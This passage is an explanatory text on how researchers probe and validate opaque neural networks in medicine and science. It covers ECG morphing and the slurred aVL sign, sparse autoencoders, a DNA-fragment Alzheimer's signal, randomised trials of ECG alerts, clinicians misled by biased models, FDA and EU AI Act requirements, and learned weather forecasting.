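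2. **Choose a starting point.** The team takes a real ECG from a low-risk patient and compresses it.
3. **Find the direction of greater risk.** The original risk network, $f$, scores the trace. Its weights no longer change. The computer works out how a small change to each number in $z$ would affect the score.
4. **Take a small step.** The computer moves the whole list slightly in that direction:

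$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\nabla_z$ is the list of effects from step 3.

5. **Redraw and repeat.** $G$ draws the new trace, and the process starts again from there until the score is high.

The podcast Code & Cure compares the result to a movie of a heartbeat becoming more dangerous. The first and last frames have far fewer irrelevant differences than the ECGs of two different patients, so a cardiologist has less to sort through.

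Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether people can learn from such pairs. They first morphed faces to look older and told participants only that the faces in each pair differed in some hidden way. After ten practice pairs, participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

The researchers then used a network that predicted from a mug shot whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. People who looked at real mug shots correctly guessed the judge's decision 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. The 54 participants who saw morphed pairs started at about the same level and reached 67% after 30 pairs with feedback. When asked what differed, many used words such as "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". The 67% measures how well they learned to predict the network's answers about artificial faces, which is easier than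 predicting a judge's decision about a real defendant.

Google researchers Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues had used a related approach in *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation* (2020). They generated altered retinal photographs to work out how a network detected diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a later method that separates the changes and shows them one at a time. A panel from several disciplines also reviews the pictures, because a feature that looks biological to a doctor may come from patients' living conditions or the way a clinic works.

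Morphing can only show features the generator can reproduce. If the autoencoder smooths away a tiny ripple that the risk network uses, the ripple will never appear in the movie, and nobody will know it is missing. A morph can also include changes that the risk network ignores. If two features nearly always occur together in real patients, the generator may change both even when only one affects the score.

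### The slurred wave in lead aVL

Cardiologists already associated many of the changes in the morphed ECGs with heart trouble. One such change was axis deviation, a tilt in the overall direction the electrical signal travels through the heart. The reappearance of these known signs is encouraging, because nobody had programmed them into either network.

Another change, new to the medical literature, appeared most clearly in aVL, the lead that records the heart's signal from the direction of the left shoulder. Each heartbeat produces a tall, narrow spike as the signal spreads through the main pumping chambers. In the high-risk versions, the end of the spike was slurred, meaning the line came down less cleanly, and the small dip that often follows was missing.

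To test this on real patients, the team had to turn "slurred" into numbers. It measured how steep the line is by the change in voltage from one reading to the next, and how abruptly the line bends by the change in that change. Anyone can calculate both from a digital ECG.

The table below compares these measurements with the network, using the referees' version of the results. Each row except the first covers the 1.8% of ECGs that the method ranked riskiest.

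| How the team chose the ECGs | Sudden deaths within a year, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All ECGs in the test | 5 |
| Steepness in aVL | 14 |
| Abruptness in aVL | 16 |
| A network trained on aVL alone | 30 |
| The network trained on all twelve leads | 61 |

By measuring the new sign, people can therefore find a group with about three times the average risk, while the full network can find one with nearly twelve times. The AUC was 0.58 for the sign, steepness in aVL, and 0.84 for the network. If we convert these AUCs into separations with the formula used for the retinal studies, the sign accounts for about a fifth of the network's signal. The researchers presented the sign as a source of ideas about what goes wrong in the heart, not as a replacement for the network.

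### A sign in one lead and a signal in all of them

One referee found it "striking and almost startling" that a single lead mattered so much, and asked whether repeating the experiment would give the same result. The authors replied that aVL had looked the most different in every run. They then measured steepness and abruptness in all twelve leads and trained a separate network on each lead.

The lead aVL did not stand out from the others. Most leads gave roughly similar results on the two measurements. The single-lead networks had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82, and the network for aVL scored 0.79, near the bottom of the range. The researchers wrote that this "challenged our prior belief". All the leads contain information that predicts death, even though the visible sign is mostly in one.

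They suggest that the signal comes from a diffuse process throughout the heart muscle. This is possible, but the twelve leads are not twelve independent measurements. They record the same heartbeat from different directions, and machines calculate aVL from two of the others:

$$\text{aVL} = \text{I} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{II}$$

A fault in one part of the heart could therefore also leave traces in many leads. The result does show that an eye-catching change in a morph may not contain most of the useful information, so the method could mislead anyone who uses it to look for the cause of a disease.

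Another referee asked whether the slurring just reflected something cardiologists already knew, since a partial block in the heart's wiring can also tilt the axis and remove the dip. After adjustment for the axis, the heart rate and the other standard measurements, steepness in aVL still predicted sudden death, with an effect about as large as that of the axis. Abruptness in aVL clearly added to the prediction of dangerous rhythms, but not of sudden death. So the sign does seem to contain some new information, but the evidence is stronger for steepness than for abruptness.

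### The sign, the network and the scars

The study makes three claims, one about patients, one about the network and one about what is happening in the heart, and any of them could be true without the others.

The truth of the claim that patients with slurred waves die suddenly more often does not depend on the network, and any hospital with ECGs and death records can test it by calculating the slurring. This is especially valuable because the team has not released the network's weights, so other researchers cannot run it on their own patients. When a referee complained, the team said it would prefer to release the weights but was unsure how European privacy law would apply.

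Morphing supports the claim that the network gives higher scores to slurred traces, since the score rises as the wave changes, but other features change too. Slurring also accounts for only a small part of what the network detects, and a cardiologist who has learned to see it still can't predict when the network will be wrong, so slurring is at best a small part of an explanation. Researchers could strengthen the claim by slurring only the end of the spike in real traces and measuring how much the score changes.

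The proposed cause of the slurring is scar tissue in the heart. This scarring, called fibrosis, can break up the electrical signal as it passes through the muscle, which would blur the end of the spike and might also set off a dangerous rhythm. Magnetic resonance scans of some of the high-risk patients showed subtle, widespread fibrosis. But doctors do not order heart scans at random, so these patients may have been more likely than others to have scarring anyway. Obermeyer calls the link preliminary, and nobody has confirmed it with biopsies. When a referee asked the authors to label the idea as speculative, they agreed that it was "very speculative".

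Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the paper, wrote in a commentary that deep learning with the right additional tools can "move beyond prediction, towards scientific discovery" (quoted in Dockrill, 2026, *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*). The new sign is a fair but modest example. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai who was not involved, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose who gets a defibrillator.

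### Taking apart the numbers inside a network

Morphing works from a network's inputs and outputs, while sparse autoencoders are a way to study what happens in between. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A single number usually responds to several unrelated patterns, rather than to just one, such as the slope of a wave. One likely reason is that networks use overlapping combinations of numbers to store more patterns than they have numbers.

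A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these combinations. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations $a$ as a much longer list $h$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$h = \max(0,\; W_1 a + b_1), \qquad \hat{a} = W_2 h + b_2$$

The entries of $h$ are called features. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the lists $b_1$ and $b_2$ hold adjustable weights, which training chooses to minimise

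$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with only a few of its features, perhaps 64 out of 30,000. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what they have in common.

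Some of the method's clearest successes are in biology. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a large model trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from across the tree of life. Its training data did not mark where genes begin and end. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and found features that became active where the coding parts of genes start or stop. Other features responded to DNA that viruses had left in bacteria, or to stretches that code for particular shapes within proteins.

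Biologists could check these features against existing gene maps, just as materials scientists could check a network against known Bragg reflections. This makes the interpretations convincing. It also means the results mostly describe the model, since biologists already knew about the genes and viruses. A feature that matched nothing on the maps would be more interesting, but it could represent undiscovered biology or be meaningless, and the autoencoder gives no way to tell which.

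In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues followed Adebayo in using random weights, training sparse autoencoders on language models that had learned nothing. By a standard automated measure, many of the features seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models. A feature that people can name is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the corresponding idea.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. In one large example, only about 30% of the features were the same each time. If a different start produces a largely different list of features, that list can't simply be the model's natural parts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. Sparse autoencoders may still help people form hypotheses,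 and researchers have since tried them on weather models, but people need another way to check what they find.

### An Alzheimer's signal in the blood

In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, described an attempt to extract a biomarker from Pleiades, a model of human DNA built by the biotechnology company Prima Mente. A biomarker is a measurable feature of the body that indicates disease or the risk of it. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Pleiades can use these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease.

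Besides their sequence of letters, the fragments have methylation marks, small chemical tags that differ between types of cell. Pleiades can rebuild fragments with 83% of the letters correct and a 91% match to the original marks, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. Goodfire used its interpretability methods to look for what mattered for Alzheimer's and found something much simpler, the lengths of the fragments.

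To test the idea, Goodfire trained a simple model on the fragment lengths alone. It had an AUC of 0.78, a stronger result than the slurred wave gave on its own. Other laboratories can test the finding without Pleiades by measuring fragment lengths in people with and without the disease. The result does not prove that Pleiades itself relies on length, because a large model could use the methylation marks even though the lengths would have been enough.

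A biological explanation is also plausible, because a fragment's length depends partly on how the cell had packed its DNA and how it died, and both could change in a brain disease. But this does not show that the fragments in these samples came from dying brain cells, since most of the loose DNA in blood comes from blood cells.

Goodfire has run a pilot study of how robust the signal is. The length of DNA fragments also depends on how staff handle the blood. If a tube stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. If a memory clinic sent its patients' samples to a distant laboratory while healthy volunteers gave blood near the laboratory, fragment length could distinguish the two groups even if the disease had no effect on it. Researchers could check for this by splitting each person's blood between two tubes, processing one immediately and the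 other a day later, and seeing whether the difference between patients and volunteers is larger than the difference between the tubes.

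## Clinical trials, explanations given to doctors, and approval by regulators

The slurred wave and the DNA fragment lengths account for only part of what the networks detect. A randomised trial can still show a hospital whether patients do better when doctors see a network's output, even if nobody knows how the network works. Trials have done the same for drugs whose workings were unknown. Nobody has yet run such a trial for the network that predicts sudden cardiac death, but researchers have tested other ECG networks on tens of thousands of patients.

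### Why a coin toss is enough

Suppose a hospital tosses a coin for each patient and shows doctors the network's warnings only if it lands heads. Because the coin doesn't depend on anything about the patients, the two groups will, on average, have the same ages, illnesses and ECG machines, and will also be alike in ways nobody recorded or thought of. If fewer patients die in the group with warnings, by more than chance would easily produce, the warnings caused the difference.

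A clinical trial can guard against shortcuts in a way that a held-out test cannot. A network that only detected which machine was used for the sickest patients would give doctors no new information, so the trial would probably show no benefit. If patients do benefit, the network is useful to those doctors whatever signal it uses.

An accurate network can also fail such a trial, because a warning helps only if a doctor reads it, acts on it and has something effective to offer. The trial therefore tests the network, its users and their hospital together.

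### Finding weak hearts

The EAGLE trial tested a network that screens ECGs for a low ejection fraction, a weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber that doctors can treat but often miss. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, Yao and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams either to see the network's results or not to see them. The teams' patients included 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had a routine ECG.

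Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction (50% or less) in 2.1% of patients in the first group and 1.6% in the second, a difference of about one diagnosis per 200 patients. Similar shares of the two groups had a heart ultrasound (19.2% and 18.2%).

The network flagged 6% of patients. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a later analysis of the trial, 49.6% of the flagged patients had an ultrasound when their doctors saw the result, compared with 38.1% when they did not. Among those scanned, the share with a seriously weak heart (an ejection fraction of 40% or less) was almost the same in both groups, about 22%, so the extra scans found weak hearts about as often as the scans doctors would have ordered anyway. About half of the flagged patients whose doctors saw the result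 still did not have an ultrasound.

According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, the doctors received, besides a score, a report with a brief description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions, and an email suggesting an ultrasound. They received follow-up emails if they neither ordered the ultrasound nor explained why. Some of the benefit may have come from this prompting. To measure how much, the researchers would have needed a third group whose doctors received the same emails about patients chosen at random.

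EAGLE is a favourable case for an opaque system because its warnings lead to an ultrasound that people can read. Doctors don't have to prescribe heart drugs based on the network's output alone, and a false alarm results in one unnecessary scan.

Two other teams have tested networks for the same condition, one among hospital patients in Taiwan and one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (2026) combines the three trials and finds 36% more new diagnoses with the networks, with a margin of error from 12% to 64%. It counts EAGLE's 22,641 patients as 12,216 to allow for similarities between patients of the same team. The agreement between such different settings is decent evidence that the networks improve diagnosis in more than one health system. However, *Artificial intelligence–enabled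 electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026), a review, notes that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show that patients end up healthier.

### An alert that reduced deaths

One trial did use death as its main outcome. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a network that predicts from an ECG whether a patient will die. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 doctors in Taiwan. For a random half of the patients, the doctor received a report from the network, with a warning if the patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of the general population. About a tenth of the patients scored that high.

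Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others. If the groups were equal in size, the difference and its margin of error are

$$0.043 - 0.036 \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.043 \times 0.957 + 0.036 \times 0.964}{7{,}980}} \;\approx\; 0.007 \pm 0.006$$

or between 1 and 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. So the alert probably saved lives, but it may have saved very few. Most of the reduction was among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate fell by about 31%. This supports the result, because doctors received warnings only about those patients. A similar fall among everyone else would have suggested that something other than the warnings was responsible.

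Lin and colleagues write that they do not fully know how the alert reduced deaths. Flagged patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart causes, compared with 2.4% of flagged patients in the other group. With roughly 800 flagged patients in each group, that is one or two deaths against about 19. This difference accounts for only about a third of the 55 or so deaths that the alert seems to have prevented. In the group without alerts, high scores predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis as well as from heart disease, so the network may have worked as a general sign of danger that made doctors look at a patient again.

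The Taiwanese trial may have overstated the effect because the same doctors treated both groups. If an alert moved one patient into an intensive care bed, an equally ill patient without an alert may have had to wait for one, and part of the difference between the groups would then reflect worse care for the second. The trial could also have understated the effect if doctors learned from the alerts what to look for and used that knowledge on everyone. EAGLE largely avoided both problems by assigning whole teams, rather than individual patients, to each group. Several of the Taiwanese researchers may also profit if hospitals outside the country's military system buy the software.

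Nobody has yet repeated the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a review, found no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its main outcome. The Taiwanese trial of a network that detects weak hearts covered 13,631 hospital patients, as Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. Its alerts led to more consultations with cardiologists and more diagnoses of weak hearts. But 4.3% of patients in one group and 4.5% in the other died within 30 days, and chance can easily explain that difference. This doesn't contradict the earlier trial, because the network looked for a narrower problem and the researchers followed patients for a shorter time.

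### A null result and a tempting comparison

In an English trial, Hill and colleagues used machine learning on medical records, not sensor data, to identify people who might have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. They invited the high-risk people in one group for testing. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025) reports that doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm in 5.63% of high-risk people in that group and 4.93% in the comparison group. The difference was not significant, although the higher rate in the invited group could make the trial look like a success.

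Among those who came for testing, however, the figure was 9.41%. Only the first comparison is protected by randomisation, because invitations were assigned at random but people chose whether to accept them. Those who already felt palpitations may have been keener to come, so the difference between 9.41% and 4.93% does not show that testing doubles the diagnoses.

*Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) describes two more trials. HEART-AI will test whether a network doubles diagnoses of structural heart disease within 90 days, and DAISEA-ECG began recruiting primary care patients in September 2025.

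Even a successful trial can miss rare harms. By the rule of three, a harm that never occurs among 8,000 patients with alerts could still affect up to about one in 2,700. A trial in Taiwan also cannot show what would happen in a hospital with fewer intensive care beds, or once doctors have grown tired of years of false alarms. Without a theory of how the alert saves lives, researchers cannot judge which of these differences matter, so they have to run more trials or watch the results closely at each new hospital.

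### Mammograms, which radiologists can read

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI on images that radiologists can check themselves. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly divided more than 105,000 women attending breast screening into two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system rated each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, with suspicious spots marked on the image.

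The radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading. Final results in January 2026 covered cancers found between screenings, which include those that radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, so the researchers concluded that the AI was no worse.

A radiologist who doubts a marked spot can enlarge it, compare it with last year's image and order a biopsy, whereas a doctor who doubts the Taiwanese alert can examine the patient but cannot find the risk in the trace. However, the Swedish system also decided which mammograms only one person would read. Radiologists could not easily check that decision without doing the reading it had saved them, so they too depended on the trial for that part of the system's work.

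### Doctors shown a biased model

Many people hope that showing doctors an explanation with each answer would let them catch individual mistakes that don't show up in a trial's average results. The computer scientist Sarah Jabbour, quoted in The Hospitalist, noted that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations as a safeguard although nobody had established that they work.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of patients with breathing trouble, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians had to judge whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. MDedge reports that 226 of them saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps, a form of saliency map.

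In three of the cases, the researchers used models that they had deliberately biased. One, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The clinicians' accuracy was as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% (both groups) | |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 64.0% |

The biased models did much more harm than the ordinary ones did good. Heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost, with a margin of error from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have made no difference. If these averages held in practice, a model without heatmaps would do more harm than good once it behaved like the biased models in about a fifth of its cases.

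The experiment tested the heatmaps under favorable conditions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could see that the marked area was not the lungs and still followed the advice. But this was an online survey without real patients, and two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be biased in this way, so better-informed clinicians might do better.

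Later experiments suggest that informing doctors isn't enough. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received sound advice from a language model scored 84.9% on diagnostic cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%.

The form of the explanation also matters. In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues gave 220 doctors AI advice on chest X-rays. Some saw the suspicious area marked, while others saw similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was right, doctors who saw the marked area were more accurate (92.8% against 85.3%). When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with the marked area and 26.1% with the similar images. The marks seem to have made doctors readier to accept the advice, which helps only when the advice is right.

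Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2023. In their experiments, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced blind reliance on the AI when they made checking its answer much easier than solving the maze alone. This may explain why the heatmaps failed. People can check a route drawn through a maze at a glance, but a doctor shown a coloured patch on an X-ray still has to make the whole diagnosis again. If an ECG looks normal to the doctor, a coloured patch on it doesn't show anything they can confirm.

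### The argument that explanations offer false hope

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer doctors a "false hope". A heatmap marks only a location in an image, so doctors tend to assume that the network relied on the same evidence they would. If the map marks the lower part of a lung, a doctor who sees a shadow there may assume that the network used the shadow, when it may have used the texture of the image.

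Like Rudin, they pointed out that such an explanation is only an approximation. Doctors would then have two things to check instead of one, and the second would have no measured error rate. They concluded that explanations can help developers study a model's general behaviour, but that hospitals should rely on thorough validation for decisions about patients.

Rudin would take this as a reason to build readable models instead. Julia Amann and colleagues defended explanations in 2020, arguing that they help settle disagreements between a doctor and a machine, whichever is wrong. A doctor who sees only the machine's number can choose between it and her own opinion only by habit or rank.

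Validation alone can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital, and saliency maps helped researchers find the marks that COVID-19 networks were using. But those researchers were looking for faults and had time and many images, while a doctor at the bedside has one patient and a reason to agree. The experiments support Ghassemi and colleagues on the use of explanations at the bedside, but they don't show that explanations are useless to developers. They also tested only heatmaps and written advice, not measurements that a doctor could check with a ruler, such as the slurring of a wave.

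### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts evidence of performance without an explanation of each answer. In 2023 it cleared a network that detects low ejection fraction from ECGs, made by Anumana, a company working with the Mayo Clinic. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. This seldom requires a randomised trial.

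Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its advice and it meets certain other conditions. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as ECGs, so a neural network that reads ECGs needs FDA approval or clearance whether or not anyone can explain it.

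The FDA's fullest advice on AI devices is still a draft, and the final version is on the agency's "B-list" of guidance it will publish as resources permit. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes 67 pages covering a product's whole life, including its data, user interface and risk management. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, lists among the agency's expectations tests on representative populations, monitoring for declining performance after sale, and a clear account of the model's architecture, though such an account does not explain the network's answers.

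The FDA first finalized its guidance on planned updates in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*) and issued the current version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can have a plan for future changes approved along with the device, and then make those changes without a new application for each. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its network on traces from new ECG machines and commit to a minimum AUC for the new version. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

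This is sensible, because nobody could run a 16,000-patient trial for every update. But a hospital may buy a network because of a randomised trial and end up using a version that has only passed a performance test. That test may not reveal that the new version treats unusual patients differently from the one in the trial. The manufacturer could run both versions on the same stored traces and count how many patients would get a different warning. The old trial is still good evidence if hardly any would, but if many would, the new version needs more evidence than a good AUC.

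### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on what users can understand. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These are AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices (Annex I), and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients (Annex III).

These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them. As the law stands in December 2026, the three articles that bear most directly on opaque systems are:

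| Article | On performance | On explanation | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, information for users | The instructions must give the tested level of accuracy and the circumstances known to affect it | Users must be able to interpret the output; the instructions must describe any ability to explain it only "where applicable" | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14, human oversight | Overseers must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance | Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, given the tools available | The same dates |
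| 86, right to explanation | Nothing | People can ask what role the AI played in a decision and what the decision's main elements were | 2 August 2026, for Annex III only |

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires manufacturers to report accuracy, but because of the words "where applicable", it doesn't clearly require them to build a network that can explain individual scores. For an ECG network, "interpret" could reasonably mean knowing that a score of 7% stands for 70 deaths among 1,000 similar patients. Manufacturers must report accuracy for particular groups of patients only "when appropriate", which is surprisingly weak given how often performance differs between groups. They must also list changes they planned in advance, much as they do in the FDA's plans.

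The European Commission's *Article 14* lets overseers disregard or reverse an output. A cardiologist could do this with any ECG score, but would have little basis for choosing which ones to reverse. The article also requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), two legal scholars, question whether the law should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly. The Pakistani experiment gives their doubt some support, since its doctors had been trained in AI and still did worse with bad advice. A hospital could comply more usefully by testing its doctors with occasional false outputs in simulated cases and measuring how many they catch.

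The European Commission's *Article 86* contains the clearest demand for an explanation. It applies when someone uses the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision harms their health, safety or rights. A patient whom a triage system placed at the back of an emergency queue might be able to use it, but a patient whose ECG network missed a weak heart generally could not. The first patient would be entitled to learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision, though not necessarily how the system arrived at its score. Article 86 took effect in August 2026 under the original timetable in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how useful the article will be before then.

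Many networks may not have to meet the new duties for years. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard describes a December 2025 proposal that would exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, while letting the Commission add specific rules later. According to the Council of the European Union, the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. If the proposal becomes law before August 2028, Articles 13 and 14 may never apply directly to a network that reads ECGs.

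## Weather forecasts learned from satellite measurements

A weather forecaster who relies on an opaque system can check its forecasts the next day, while a cardiologist may wait a year to learn whether an ECG network's warning was right. Weather centres now run such systems several times a day and score every forecast against what happened, so these systems have a record that no other opaque system in daily use can match.

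### What a satellite measures

Air, clouds, land and sea give off infrared and microwave radiation, which people cannot see. Weather satellites measure its strength at chosen frequencies, called channels. At some microwave frequencies, most of the radiation they measure comes from oxygen, which is evenly mixed through the air, so the reading depends mainly on how warm the air is.

A satellite reading combines radiation from a deep layer of air, so it is not the temperature at a particular place. It also depends on the viewing angle, because a satellite looks through more air at the edge of its scan than straight down. *Learning from nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can change the reading by about 10 degrees. That can be much larger than the differences that matter for a forecast.

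Physics-based models need temperatures, winds and pressures at every point on a grid. Weather centres estimate these by data assimilation. A computer takes a recent short forecast, calculates what each instrument would have measured if that forecast were right, and adjusts the forecast to agree better with the actual readings. The adjusted forecast, called an analysis, is a set of weather maps that any meteorologist can read. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses over 20 million observations in this way every 12 hours. It has also produced such maps for past decades, in a collection called ERA5.

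### Learning from maps or from measurements

Most learned weather models train on these maps. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) both do so. In each training step, the network receives recent maps and predicts the map for six hours later. The training program then calculates a loss, roughly

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} w_i\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

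where $y_i$ is a value on the real map, such as the temperature over Paris, $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's prediction and $w_i$ sets how much that value counts. To forecast ten days ahead, the network takes its own output as its next input, 40 times over. GraphCast did this in under a minute and beat the best operational single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures, as Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) reported in *GraphCast*.

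These networks are opaque, but they start from maps that people can read and that physics helped to produce. GraphDOP, an experimental ECMWF model, does not use such maps. Alexe, Boucher and colleagues trained it on observations from 2004 to 2021 (*GraphDOP*, 2024). The network receives 12 hours of readings from satellites, weather stations, balloons and buoys, and predicts the readings for the next 12 hours. The loss has the same form as before, but $y_i$ is now an instrument reading.

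GraphDOP internally represents the atmosphere with 1,024 numbers at each of 40,320 points, about 41 million in all, and nobody chose what any of them should mean. If an AIFS forecast goes wrong, a meteorologist can check whether the starting map put a storm in the wrong place, but GraphDOP has no starting map. People can still read its forecasts, because it can predict what a weather station would record at any location, including places without one.

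ECMWF's researchers gave up the maps partly because a network trained on them inherits their errors. Data assimilation has also traditionally discarded many readings affected by cloud, because the physics is hard to calculate, and GraphDOP can learn from those readings. GraphDOP is not entirely separate from physics, since the team removed some grossly wrong observations by comparing them with ERA5.

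Other systems combine the two approaches. Aardvark Weather (Allen, Markou and colleagues, *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, 2025) forecasts directly from observations, but it trained on ERA5 before it trained on observations. Google's WeatherNext 3 starts from an analysis and adds hourly satellite images, which are more recent. At 14:00, the latest image shows the atmosphere at 13:00, while the latest available analysis describes it at 06:00 (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026).

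### Scores against physics-based models

By late 2026, learned models were in routine use, but ECMWF still ran its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), beside them:

| System | Starts from | Status | Grid spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS (physics-based) | Analysis | Operational | 9 km |
| AIFS | The same analysis | Operational since February 2025 | 31 km |
| WeatherNext 3 | Analysis and satellite images | Operational | About 11 km at the surface |
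| ECMWF's observation-only models | Observations | Daily real-time prototype | About 100 km and 30 km |

In 2025, AIFS forecasts had errors 5 to 15% lower than IFS forecasts for most variables up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. For rain, AIFS was as accurate as the IFS up to a day further ahead, so an AIFS forecast for Friday could be as good as an IFS forecast for Thursday. Hahner and Zampieri (2026), in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, found a gain of about a day for nearly all the marine variables they tested.

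Averages can hide occasional large errors, so Haiden (2026) counted these in temperature forecasts made five days ahead. Outside the tropics, AIFS typically made 10 to 20% fewer large errors than the IFS in winter. Over Europe, AIFS was not always better.

AIFS is also much better than the IFS at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, but it tends to underestimate their intensity. Learned models need not have this weakness. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on a database of past cyclones as well as on analyses. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet et al., 2026) reports that it predicted intensity better than specialised physics-based models, and that its track forecasts gained more than a day of lead time over the best global models. The model has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it.

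The observation-only models are catching up. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues report in *AI-DOP* that, in tests for June 2022, GraphDOP's temperature forecasts near the ground started with a typical error of 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the IFS at the same resolution. This advantage disappeared by the fourth day. Higher in the atmosphere, outside the tropics, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the IFS was better. The comparison near the ground somewhat overstates GraphDOP's advantage, because weather services usually correct the IFS's raw output for local conditions. These corrections typically cut its errors at weather stations by 10 to 15%, which would reduce the 2.4 degrees to between 2.0 and 2.2.

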